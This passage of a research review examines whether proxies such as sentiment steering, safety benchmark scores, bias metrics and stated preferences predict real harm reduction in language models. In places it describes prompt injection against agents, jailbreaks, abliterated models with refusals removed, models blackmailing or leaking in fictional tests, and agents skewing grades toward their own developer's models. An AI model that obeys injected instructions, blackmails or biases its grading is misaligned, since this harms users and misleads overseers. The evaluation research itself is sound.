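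*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) used sentiment to test PPLM, a method for steering GPT-2 without changing its parameters. Before each new word, a small classifier estimates how positive the text is becoming. PPLM calculates a small change to the model's internal record of the preceding text that would raise this estimate, applies it, and repeats the process three to ten times. A second adjustment keeps the wording close to what the unmodified model would write. Combining this steering with selecting the best of several drafts raised the share of passages that people judged to have the requested sentiment from 19% to 74%.

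Dathathri and colleagues presented this as evidence of control over text in general. They treated toxicity as a separate use and trained a separate classifier for it. The share of toxic passages fell from 64% to 5% when the prompts were strings of words that other researchers had designed to provoke racist output. When the prompt was just the name of an ethnic or religious group, toxicity fell for two groups, from 10% to 6% and from 12% to 4%, but rose for a third, from 8% to 10%.

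In *DEXPERTS*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) were mainly concerned that language models produce offensive text, and they added sentiment to show that their method, DExperts, worked on more than one problem. Two years later, Rafailov and colleagues chose film reviews because a classifier could supply an exactly known goal. Li and colleagues came closest to treating positive sentiment as an alignment goal in itself, describing the film-review task as aligning models to write positive comments.

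None of these papers argues that a method's success with sentiment predicts its success in preventing harm.

### How DExperts steers a model

A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. DExperts adjusts the scores with the help of two further models. The expert has learned from text with the wanted quality, and the anti-expert from text with the unwanted one. All three models read the same text so far, and each scores the possible next words. DExperts then combines the scores:

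new probabilities = softmax[z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)]

Here z is the original model's score for a word, z⁺ the expert's and z⁻ the anti-expert's. The number α sets the strength of the steering. The same rule in terms of probabilities is:

new probability ∝ P × (P⁺ ÷ P⁻)^α

A word therefore becomes more likely if the expert favours it more than the anti-expert does. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence about a man who grabs something after a woman rejects his advance. If the next word is "her", the sentence is becoming violent, whereas "his" could begin a harmless phrase such as "his coat".

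As an invented example, suppose "her" and "his" are the only two options, and the original model gives "her" a probability of 60%, the expert 50% and the anti-expert 80%. With α = 2, the weight for "her" is 0.6 × (0.5 ÷ 0.8)² = 0.23, and the weight for "his" is 0.4 × (0.5 ÷ 0.2)² = 2.5. After rescaling, the probability of "her" is about 9%. With α = 1, it would be 27%.

Before this step, DExperts discards the words that the original model gives a low probability. The experts can therefore change the ranking of plausible words but can't add a word that doesn't fit, which helps keep the text fluent.

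For toxicity, Liu and colleagues trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million that no annotator had marked as toxic. For sentiment, they trained the two models on about 4,000 positive and 4,000 negative film reviews. About 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training on one graphics card were also enough to bring GPT-2's toxicity down to roughly the level of the strongest rival method.

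### Comparing the two effects across methods

Liu and colleagues tested several methods on both tasks but did not calculate how the two sets of results were related. The illustrative calculation below uses their published figures.

For sentiment, they used 5,000 neutral prompts, which GPT-2 continues positively about half the time, and counted the positive continuations with a classifier. For toxicity, they used 10,000 harmless prompts and generated 25 continuations of each. They scored every continuation from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, then took the highest score for each prompt and averaged these across prompts.

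Besides PPLM and DExperts, the comparison includes four other approaches:

- DAPT continues training GPT-2 on the 2% of web documents that a classifier rates as most positive or least toxic.
- GeDi reweights the possible next words with a model that estimates which class of text each would lead to.
- "Expert alone" generates text directly from the expert, without GPT-2.
- "Anti-expert only" is DExperts with GPT-2 itself in the role of the expert.

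| Method | Positive continuations | Gain over GPT-2 (points) | Average maximum toxicity | Fall from GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 50.0% | – | 0.527 | – |
| PPLM | 52.7% | 2.7 | 0.520 | 0.007 |
| Anti-expert only | 60.7% | 10.7 | 0.352 | 0.175 |
| DAPT | 77.2% | 27.2 | 0.428 | 0.099 |
| Expert alone | 79.8% | 29.8 | 0.485 | 0.042 |
| GeDi | 86.0% | 36.0 | 0.363 | 0.164 |
| DExperts, small | 94.6% | 44.6 | 0.302 | 0.225 |
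| DExperts, medium | 94.3% | 44.3 | 0.307 | 0.220 |
| DExperts, large | 94.5% | 44.4 | 0.314 | 0.213 |

Across all eight variants, sentiment gains account for half of the variation in toxicity reductions (trial-level R² = 0.50). But the three sizes of DExperts are almost the same intervention, so counting all three gives extra weight to the method that did best on both tasks. Keeping only the large version of DExperts lowers R² to 0.32.

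DExperts ranked first at both steering sentiment and reducing toxicity, so the steering tasks would have led a researcher to the best method for reducing toxicity. The six distinct methods form 15 pairs, and in 11 of them the method with the larger sentiment gain also reduced toxicity more. Random rankings would agree at least that well about one time in seven.

The two exceptions that stand out are the anti-expert alone, which raised positive sentiment by only 11 points but cut toxicity by a third, and the expert alone, which raised positive sentiment by 30 points but cut toxicity by only 8%. A researcher who screened methods on sentiment would probably have dropped the anti-expert, even though it was the second-best of the six at reducing toxicity.

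A plausible reason for this reversal is that writing positively requires a particular kind of text, while almost any continuation without abuse avoids toxicity. Liu and colleagues concluded that steering away from negative text gives too little guidance about how to write positively. For avoiding toxicity, an example of what to avoid may be more useful than an example of what to write. If this is right, the mismatch would affect many other harms too, because preventing harm is usually a matter of avoidance.

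With six points, the result depends heavily on which methods and prompts the calculation includes.

| Data in the calculation | R² |
|---|---|
| All eight variants | 0.50 |
| Six distinct methods | 0.32 |
| Six methods without the anti-expert only | 0.76 |
| Six methods without PPLM | 0.04 |
| Six methods, with sentiment measured on negative prompts | 0.01 |

The last row uses prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, so a method had to reverse the sentiment. The expert alone did best, raising the share of positive continuations from 0% to 44%, compared with 36% for large DExperts. Results on this harder sentiment test did not predict toxicity in these data, although one might expect it to be the better proxy for preventing harm under pressure.

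Even for the R² of 0.32, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying correlation runs from −0.45 to 0.94, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderately negative relationship to a nearly perfect positive one. The interval is this wide because the comparison includes so few methods. Measurement error is unlikely to be the main cause of the scatter, since most of the methods produced well over 100,000 continuations for each task.

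The methods are also unlikely to be a representative sample. Researchers have mostly developed steering methods for toxicity, sentiment and topic, and a method that worked on only one of these would have been less likely to become a standard comparison. The relationship between sentiment control and toxicity avoidance may therefore be stronger among published methods than among new ones.

The calculation also tests something narrower than a drug trial does, because in a trial the same pill changes both cholesterol and the risk of death. Here the researchers fitted each method separately to each task, with different training data and, for DExperts, a different strength. The table therefore shows whether a method that works for sentiment also works when fitted to toxicity, which is the relevant question for someone choosing a method to develop. It does not show whether making a model's text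 more positive also makes it less toxic, because Liu and colleagues graded the sentiment-steered text for sentiment, fluency and diversity, but not for toxicity.

### Human ratings of a second set of methods

The same calculation can be done with human ratings from Ashok and Póczos (2024), *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*. They applied five methods to Mistral 7B, a newer and larger model than GPT-2. Three people rated each output from 1 to 10, for 50 prompts per task. The baseline is greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word.

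Reranking generates several complete continuations and keeps the one a classifier scores highest. FUDGE uses a classifier that predicts from an unfinished text whether the finished text will have the desired quality. NeuroLogic extends each possible next word into a likely continuation and scores that continuation. Air-Decoding is a variant of DExperts designed to keep the steering from damaging the text.

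| Method on Mistral 7B | Non-toxic rating | Gain | Positive rating | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 6.48 | – | 7.26 | – |
| Air-Decoding | 6.57 | 0.09 | 7.02 | −0.24 |
| Reranking | 6.84 | 0.36 | 7.41 | 0.15 |
| DExperts | 7.22 | 0.74 | 7.39 | 0.13 |
| FUDGE | 7.38 | 0.90 | 7.63 | 0.37 |
| NeuroLogic | 7.42 | 0.94 | 7.57 | 0.31 |

These figures give an R² of 0.82, much higher than for GPT-2, but this depends a good deal on Air-Decoding, which did badly on both tasks. Without Air-Decoding, R² is 0.54. With all five methods, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.11 to 0.99.

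Some of the differences are also too small to trust. Ashok and Póczos report average standard deviations of 0.43 for the toxicity ratings and 0.51 for the sentiment ratings, which are not margins of error for the averages. If they describe variation among the 50 outputs, the difference between two methods' average sentiment ratings has a margin of error of roughly ±0.2. The gains for reranking and DExperts are smaller than that, so the sentiment results don't distinguish either method from doing nothing. On toxicity, the gain for DExperts was well above the corresponding margin.

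Ashok and Póczos ran the two closest competitors, FUDGE and NeuroLogic, on four models: Falcon, MPT, and two versions of Mistral. The method with the higher sentiment rating also had the better toxicity rating on only one model. Most of the gaps between the two methods' ratings are within the noise, but a researcher choosing between similar methods would face gaps of about this size.

Asking the instruction-following version of Mistral for positive or non-toxic text beat every steering method on both tasks. Its text was rated 7.86 for avoiding toxicity and 8.11 for positivity, close to the ratings for a human writer's text. Sentiment may therefore be good enough to separate an effective approach from a poor one, even if it can't rank the best ones.

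### Film reviews beside harmless answers

Toxic wording is only part of what people mean by a harmful answer. Two papers measured positive film reviews alongside something closer to harmlessness.

Li and colleagues tested both tasks on LLaMA 7B using RAIN, the method that has a model check its own unfinished answer and go back. RAIN raised the share of positive reviews from 62% to 82%, but the share of harmless answers only from 64% to 69%. Harmlessness improved much more on LLaMA 30B, but they did not test sentiment on that model.

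Their check of the models' self-assessments suggests why. RAIN depends on the model recognising a bad answer. LLaMA 7B could tell harmful answers from harmless ones only 52% of the time, about as well as guessing, whereas the 30-billion-parameter model was right 81% of the time. A small model may easily recognise a gloomy review but not dangerous advice, so a sentiment test on it could make the method look readier for safety work than it is.

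*An Uncertainty-Driven Adaptive Self-Alignment Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) introduces UDASA, a method that has a model write several answers to each question and estimates how uncertain each is in meaning, factual accuracy and safety. UDASA then trains the model to prefer the least uncertain answer, starting with pairs in which the difference is clearest. The researchers compared UDASA with RAIN on film reviews and on resistance to attacks in which an algorithm adds text to a harmful request to make the model comply. The results for Vicuna 7B, with GPT-4 as the judge, were as follows.

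| Version of Vicuna 7B | Positive film reviews | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 64.2% | 85% |
| With RAIN | 88.7% | 72% |
| With UDASA | 90.7% | 61% |

Both methods improved both measures, and the ranking is the same, but the sizes of the gains are only weakly related. RAIN raised the film-review score by 24.5 points and reduced successful attacks by 13 points. UDASA added only 2 points on film reviews but reduced successful attacks by a further 11. Once nine reviews in ten are positive, the film-review score can't rise much further, even if most attacks still succeed.

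The same paper reports harmlessness and sentiment for seven versions of UDASA, with some stages or signals missing. Across these versions, R² is 0.84, the highest in any of these comparisons. This correlation is weak support for using sentiment to choose between different methods, because all seven versions are variations on a single method. Removing the safety signal lowered the harmlessness score from 7.0 to 6.7 out of 10, as did removing the signal about consistent meaning. Removing the signal about facts lowered it to 6.6.

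The part of UDASA designed for safety therefore improved harmlessness no more than the other parts did. Removing any part probably made the training worse overall, which lowered all the scores together. If so, sentiment scores would track overall training quality and might not reflect a change that affected only safety.

### From a toxicity score to a harm

A lower toxicity score is itself a proxy, and Liu and colleagues checked it against human judgement. They showed people pairs of continuations, one from GPT-2 and one from DExperts. People picked the DExperts text as less toxic only 10 percentage points more often than the GPT-2 text. According to the classifier, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 52% with GPT-2 to 13% with DExperts.

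The two results are compatible because the classifier's figure covers the worst of 25 attempts, while the human comparison covers one. If every prompt carried the same risk, a 52% chance of at least one toxic text in 25 would mean about 3% of individual texts were toxic, so most pairs in the human comparison would contain no toxic text. The worst-case figure is useful for a company that serves millions of people, but it makes the change look much larger than one user would notice.

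Errors in the classifier are a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which such classifiers overestimated the toxicity of text that mentions minority groups and text by members of racial minorities. A steering method could therefore lower its toxicity score by making a model avoid these subjects and ways of writing, which would make the model less useful to the people the method was partly meant to protect.

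This error can also affect the methods. For DAPT, the researchers selected the training documents with Perspective API, the same classifier that later graded the results. Any group or dialect that the classifier wrongly marked as toxic would disappear from the training text, and its absence would improve the final score. The sentiment test has a similar problem because its classifier was trained on the same collection of film reviews as the DExperts models. This overlap may account for some of DExperts' lead on sentiment.

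Human judges remove some of these errors, but only for the text they read. In the toxicity experiment, each continuation was at most 20 tokens, or about 15 words, which is long enough for an insult but too short for most plans. A low score shows that a model has become less likely to produce abuse within a sentence, but it is almost no evidence of how the model would respond to a request for detailed instructions.

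### Why wording may carry over and plans may not

DExperts raises or lowers the probability of each next word according to what two small models have learned, and the same formula applies to both sentiment and toxicity. Both are usually visible in individual words or short phrases. This shared mechanism is the best reason to expect that a method that controls sentiment will also control toxic wording, and the results for GPT-2 and Mistral modestly support that expectation.

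Harmful advice often consists of ordinary words. Suppose a user asks how many tablets of a painkiller to take, and the model is choosing between "two" and "twelve". Training an anti-expert on abusive comments doesn't teach it which number is harmful, so the ratio P⁺ ÷ P⁻ will be close to 1 for both, and DExperts will leave the original model's choice almost unchanged. An anti-expert trained on dangerous medical advice might do better, but it would have to learn which doses are dangerous, while recognising a cheerful sentence requires no such knowledge.

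Plans are also harder to evaluate because their harm may depend on how the steps fit together. Each step in a fraud, such as registering a company or writing an invoice, can be harmless by itself. A method that evaluates one word or even one sentence at a time could pass every step. Methods that look ahead, such as NeuroLogic and RAIN, are better able to detect the harm, provided that whatever scores the finished text can detect it.

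Ashok and Póczos provide some evidence that control of style doesn't extend to other kinds of control. They tested tasks about the structure of a text as well as its style. Asking Mistral for positive text worked about as well as having a person write it, but when they asked for text with exactly two verbs, both Mistral and NeuroLogic failed every time. Counting verbs is not a safety task, and newer models would do much better at it. The result still shows that a method can come close to human performance on sentiment and fail completely when success depends on the text as a whole.

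Steering towards positive sentiment can also remove information that people need. In a preliminary experiment, Liu and colleagues used DExperts to rewrite sentences. One input praised a restaurant's food but complained about its horrible staff and very rude workers. When steered towards positive sentiment, the system rewrote this as "A very nice restaurant". That rewrite would pass a sentiment classifier, although it omits the warning about the staff.

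## Correlations between safety benchmarks across models

Few researchers have measured how a large number of interventions change both a proxy and a harm. They much more often run two benchmarks on a collection of finished models and correlate the scores. A high correlation shows that the two tests rank those models similarly, which supports only the claim about ranking among the four that Schultzberg separates. It does not show that an intervention that raises one score will also raise the other.

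Scores on two safety benchmarks may rise together across models only because some developers put more work into every part of training. Scores can also be uncorrelated because developers work on the two benchmarks separately, even though a single change, such as training a model to refuse more often, would improve both.

### General capability

The main common cause to worry about is general capability, meaning how well a model does on tests of knowledge, reasoning and language. If capability is the only thing that connects two tests X and Y, and the relations are linear, then

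correlation of X with Y = (correlation of X with capability) × (correlation of Y with capability)

Two safety tests that each correlate with capability at 0.8 would therefore correlate with each other at 0.64 if they had nothing else in common. Researchers can remove capability's contribution with a partial correlation, which means predicting both scores from capability and correlating the prediction errors.

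Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety benchmarks track capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, put the tests on a common scale, and found the weighted combination on which the models differed most. This capability score accounted for 71% of the variation in the 12 test scores. They then computed the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, which compares only the order of the models. On every safety benchmark, a higher score meant a safer model.

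| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
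| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get past safety training | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. A safety benchmark that correlates with capability at 0.8 is therefore hard to tell apart from a capability test, and about half of the benchmarks had this problem. A developer could raise its score on them by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Tests of what a model knows about ethics tracked capability, while two tests of how models tend to behave correlated negatively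 with it. Ren and colleagues warn against treating this pattern as a rule, because predictions based on plausible arguments about which benchmarks would track capability had often been wrong.

A benchmark that correlates highly with general capability can still be useful. If more capable models really do repeat fewer falsehoods, TruthfulQA measures a real benefit, but one that would probably have come without any safety research. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a test that produced random numbers would also have one.

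One result from Ren and colleagues shows why a correlation across models isn't enough to determine the effect of an intervention. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a model gives and the actual outcome, so lower is better. It reflects both accuracy and calibration, which is whether a model that is 70% sure is right 70% of the time. A model that is 60% sure of every yes-or-no answer and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. A model that is 90% sure and right 90% of the time is no better calibrated, but its score is 0.09. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration alone had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score can therefore mislead when used to rank models by calibration, but Ren and colleagues point out that it can work well for comparing ways to recalibrate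 a single model, because the model's accuracy then stays about the same.

### Benchmarks for agents

More recently, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) studied agents, whose actions are on the second rung of the ladder of harms. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, they ran 12 models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks on request. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical or safety rules to reach a performance target.

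The four rankings had almost nothing in common. Grok 4.20 had the worst scores on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the best on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on ODCV-Bench, but every AgentDojo attack on it succeeded. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.10. Four unrelated rankings would average about 0.25.

InjecAgent contributed little to this result, because 10 of the 11 models in the calculation scored exactly zero on it. The other three benchmarks still don't agree when it is left out. Their W, recalculated from the published scores, is 0.19, while unrelated rankings would average 0.33. The three complete failures on AgentDojo are also somewhat suspect. Li, Fung and colleagues regard them as real weaknesses because AgentDojo's separate settings, such as banking and travel, ranked models similarly, but a fault in the setup that affected every setting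 would produce the same pattern.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on three of the same benchmarks and on R-Judge, in which a model judges whether records of other agents' actions are unsafe. Only five models completed AgentDojo, so the main comparison covers 18 models on the other three benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B ranked first of the 18 on AgentHarm and last at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well by failing at the tasks.

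Early in the project, with seven models, AgentHarm and R-Judge had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between refusing harmful tasks and recognising harmless ones. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Many published comparisons of benchmarks use seven or fewer models.

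Wang and colleagues then compared the benchmarks with three separately measured outcomes: success at ordinary customer-service tasks, avoidance of blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safety training). The rows for safety scores show partial correlations, adjusted for two knowledge tests.

| Predictor | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
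|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tests alone | 0.60 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
| R-Judge (recognising harmless records) | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

The correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks is the strongest evidence in the study that one safety test can predict another. Capability can't explain the correlation, because the knowledge tests had almost no relation to jailbreak resistance in these models. But the sample was 19 models from only eight developers, and models from one developer tend to be alike. When the researchers resampled whole developers, the 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. Squaring those figures shows that AgentHarm could account for between 3% and 94% of the variation in jailbreak ranks.

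The result also leaves out two models that couldn't complete AgentHarm. The correlation stayed between 0.46 and 0.78 whatever scores the researchers assigned to them, but the interval around it would have included zero if both had scored 0.90. Both tests use graders from OpenAI, although replacing the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate judged by a Gemini model only lowered the correlation to 0.67.

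The most important limit is that both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. Their correlation of 0.72 could reasonably encourage someone concerned about misuse by users. But AgentHarm was a poor guide to harm that a model starts by itself. Its correlation with whether the same models would blackmail someone in a story without being asked was 0.13, which chance could easily explain.

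These correlations also depend on which models researchers include. Adding newer and different models, for a total of about 40, weakened the correlation between knowledge and avoiding blackmail from −0.44 to −0.16 and raised the one for jailbreaks from 0.08 to 0.34. Both changes are within the margin of error. Ren and colleagues had found correlations of −0.28 to −0.43 for jailbreaks with older models and different attacks. Models with similar knowledge scores also differed in safety depending on the developer. Heavily training models to refuse raises their scores on every refusal test, so part of any correlation across models may reflect differences between developers.

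### Prompts, judges and scoring rules

Two benchmarks for the same harm can give different results because they score answers differently. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* separates the effect of scoring from the effect of the prompts by giving 13 open models the prompts from five benchmarks and scoring every answer with all five benchmarks' scoring procedures. A procedure includes the judge model, its instructions and the threshold for calling an answer unsafe.

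Changing the scoring procedure moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, with a typical standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points compared with 9.9. This held for only 8 of the 13 models, so the difference is only suggestive. The effect of the scoring procedure was clear in the most extreme case, where the procedure from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark marked 97% of the answers to its own prompts as unsafe, while the other four procedures marked between 12% and 45% of the same answers as unsafe. The experiment didn't vary the judge model and the instructions separately, so it can't show which matters more.

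The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks whatever the combination. Models in the middle changed rank, and one fine-tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 ranks. A researcher comparing two similar methods is more likely to be working with models in the middle than at the extremes.

R-Judge shows how much the scoring rule can matter when the answers stay the same. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores

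F1 = 2π ÷ (1 + π)

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this program scores 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that it beat five of 21 models, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. The scoring rule also determines whether R-Judge looks like a capability test. F1 correlated with scores on a standard knowledge test at 0.76, but the share of harmless records that models recognised correlated with those scores at only 0.16.

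### Bias in representations and in applications

Research on bias comes closer to testing an intervention, because researchers have deliberately changed the proxy and looked for an effect on the outcome. Earlier language systems represented each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, with similar lists for related words. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures, for example, how much closer career words are to male words than to female words, compared with family words. Researchers can run it without building an application, and many used it to judge whether they had made a system fairer.

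In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) made word embeddings more or less biased by removing sentences from the training text or by moving words closer together or further apart after training. They built applications on each version and measured how much worse these performed for one group than for another. One application identified whom a pronoun refers to, such as whether "she" means the nurse or the farmer in a sentence that mentions both. The others detected hate speech in English or Spanish.

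Across hundreds of trained models, WEAT had no reliable relation to application bias. For pronouns, the two had a moderate positive correlation with one kind of embedding and none with another. For English hate speech, they seemed to have no relation overall. But for one of the two measures used there, the correlation was positive among embeddings changed after training and negative among those whose training text had changed, and these canceled out when the two groups were pooled.

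Later work suggests that part of the problem was a mismatch between the tests. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists taken from the applications' test data. The correlations for pronouns became moderate to high, while those for hate speech stayed near zero. Some bias in handling pronouns remained even when WEAT showed none. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) also found that some internal measures correlated strongly with bias in an application and others much less.

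Sharing a dataset can also make a proxy look better than it is. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an internal measure that had correlated strongly with application bias when both were computed on the same dataset. When the internal measure was computed on a different dataset, R² was 0.025, so some of the original agreement may have come from the shared data. Similarly, a classifier trained on the same film reviews as a steering method may favour that method.

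Simple tests were no better at predicting results on realistic tasks in *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024). The paper used three short tests of gender bias about occupations, such as whether "he" or "she" follows the name of a job. It then applied the same measures to bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English, all written by seven models. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three short tests. It was the least biased in only two of the nine comparisons on realistic tasks, while a model picked at random each time would be the least biased in three on average. With so few models, this can't rule out a modest relation. But results on the realistic tasks barely agreed with one another either, so a bedtime-story test would also have been a poor guide to bias in the language exercises.

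### Stated preferences and actions

Another easy measurement is to ask a model what it prefers. If preferences predicted actions, researchers could look for dangerous goals with a questionnaire. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, tested whether they do, without instructing models to act on their preferences. The comparison is within each model, between things it likes more and things it likes less.

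Slama and colleagues measured the preferences of five models in two ways, and all five gave consistent answers. The models' donation advice to simulated users followed those preferences, and they refused more requests that involved entities they liked less. On a set of yes-or-no questions, two models were more accurate for entities they preferred, by less than one percentage point, while one showed the opposite and two showed no clear difference. On complex agentic tasks, the researchers found no evidence that preferences affected performance.

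The pattern fits the gap between the first two rungs of the ladder, since stated preferences predicted what models said better than how well they worked. It doesn't prove that agents ignore their preferences. In an exploratory experiment, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. They also had coding agents grade answers that all came from one model but were labelled as coming from different ones. Agents running Claude scored answers higher when the label named an older Claude model than when it named a GPT model. A preference may have more effect on tasks where it can easily change the result, and a grade is easier to skew than a long piece of work.

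*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from one-off choices and from their play in strategic games. The one-off choices suggested much more concern for the other player and for the environment than the games did. Tests of this kind have predicted people's behaviour, but researchers can't assume that they will also predict models' behaviour.

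### Finding faults and building convergent evidence

A benchmark can still be useful if it doesn't predict anything. If an agent sends a customer's data to an attacker during a test, the developer has found a fault to fix, whatever other benchmarks show. In Li, Fung and colleagues' comparison, attacks from InjecAgent succeeded against Llama 4 Maverick 42% of the time and against no other model more than 2% of the time. That result is useful even though Maverick did well on ODCV-Bench. Yu and colleagues, whose review of 210 safety benchmarks is mostly critical, also accept that benchmarks can reveal vulnerabilities.

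The reply is right about failures but much weaker about passes. It also assumes that the failures are real, which the 97% unsafe rate from one scoring procedure makes doubtful in some cases. Benchmarks tend to test for similar faults, and two with the same omissions can agree perfectly while both miss a harm. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of benchmarks test only risks that researchers had already defined, and that only 34% state which risks they leave out. They describe these counts as indicative because they come from manual coding.

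In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed that a test of a trait should agree more with a different kind of test of the same trait than with the same kind of test of another trait. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* applies this principle to harms. The table compares how closely the model rankings from different benchmarks agree on the same harm with how closely the rankings from a single benchmark agree across different harms.

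| Harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Physical harm | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Fraud narrowly passes. The high figures in both columns suggest that the benchmarks mostly measure a general willingness to comply, and little that is specific to fraud or malware. For privacy scores, the benchmark is more informative than the topic.

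Convincing evidence would show that tests with no prompts or judges in common agree across many models from many developers, after adjusting for capability. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test come closest to this. The tests would also need to agree when someone deliberately changes a model. The crossed evaluation allows a crude check of this, because three of its 13 models were "abliterated", or altered to suppress refusals. Two of the three stayed among the four least safe models under every combination of prompts and scoring that could tell models apart. The benchmarks can therefore agree about a change that removes almost all refusals, but most alignment methods make much smaller changes.

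## Training experiments that measure both proxy and harm

Training experiments provide evidence that comparisons of finished models can't, because researchers change one model and then measure both the proxy and the harm in it. They are the closest AI counterpart to a drug trial. Most of the proxies in these experiments, such as refusing dangerous requests in chat, are much closer to serious harm than film reviews are, so they should stand in for it more easily.

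### General preferences and five measures of trust

Developers often train a chat model on people's choices between pairs of answers, some judged for helpfulness and some for harmlessness. They hope the model will also become more trustworthy in ways the choices don't cover. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) tested this hope by comparing three training methods on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains it to score well with a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), developed by Rafailov and colleagues, trains it directly on the choices, without a reward model.

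| Measure | Before | SFT | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, worst of five continuations (0 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Agreement with stereotypes | 37.5% | 86.0% | 100% | 80.1% |
| Immoral actions the model did not call immoral | 37.8% | 21.1% | 20.5% | 53.9% |
| Leaks of private details | 91.7% | 91.8% | 92.9% | 91.1% |
| Correct answers about common misconceptions | 37.9% | 25.6% | 24.2% | 30.5% |

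SFT and PPO clearly improved only the recognition of immoral actions, and even that gain may reflect a general tendency to answer "yes". In the stereotype test, a model counts as biased if it gives "yes" a higher probability than "no" when asked whether it agrees with a stereotype. Li and colleagues suspect that the helpfulness examples taught the models to agree with users. In the morality test, "yes" is the correct answer because the question is whether an immoral action is against human morality. A tendency to answer "yes" would therefore worsen the stereotype score and improve the morality score, as happened with SFT and PPO.

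The effects also depended on model size. PPO cut toxicity from 0.30 to 0.08 in the smallest Pythia model but raised it from 0.48 to 0.62 in the one with 2.8 billion parameters. DPO reduced privacy leaks from 82% to 17% at 2.8 billion parameters but hardly changed them at 6.9 billion. A researcher who tested PPO only on the smallest model would have missed that it made the larger ones more toxic.

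### Refusing in words and refusing to act

Safety training has mostly taught models to refuse in words, but an agent does harm through tool calls, the structured commands that make other software act. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares how models respond to matched versions of harmful requests in plain chat and with tools, such as one that changes a student's grade. Five open models refused between 44% and 76% of the requests in chat. When given tools, they made unsafe calls for 10% to 52% of the requests they had refused in chat.

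The chat refusal rate poorly predicted which models would act safely. Qwen3-14B refused 75% of harmful requests in chat and had the largest gap between words and actions. Command R 7B refused 67% and had the smallest gap, but mainly because it seldom used tools. Every tool call it made in response to a harmful request was unsafe.

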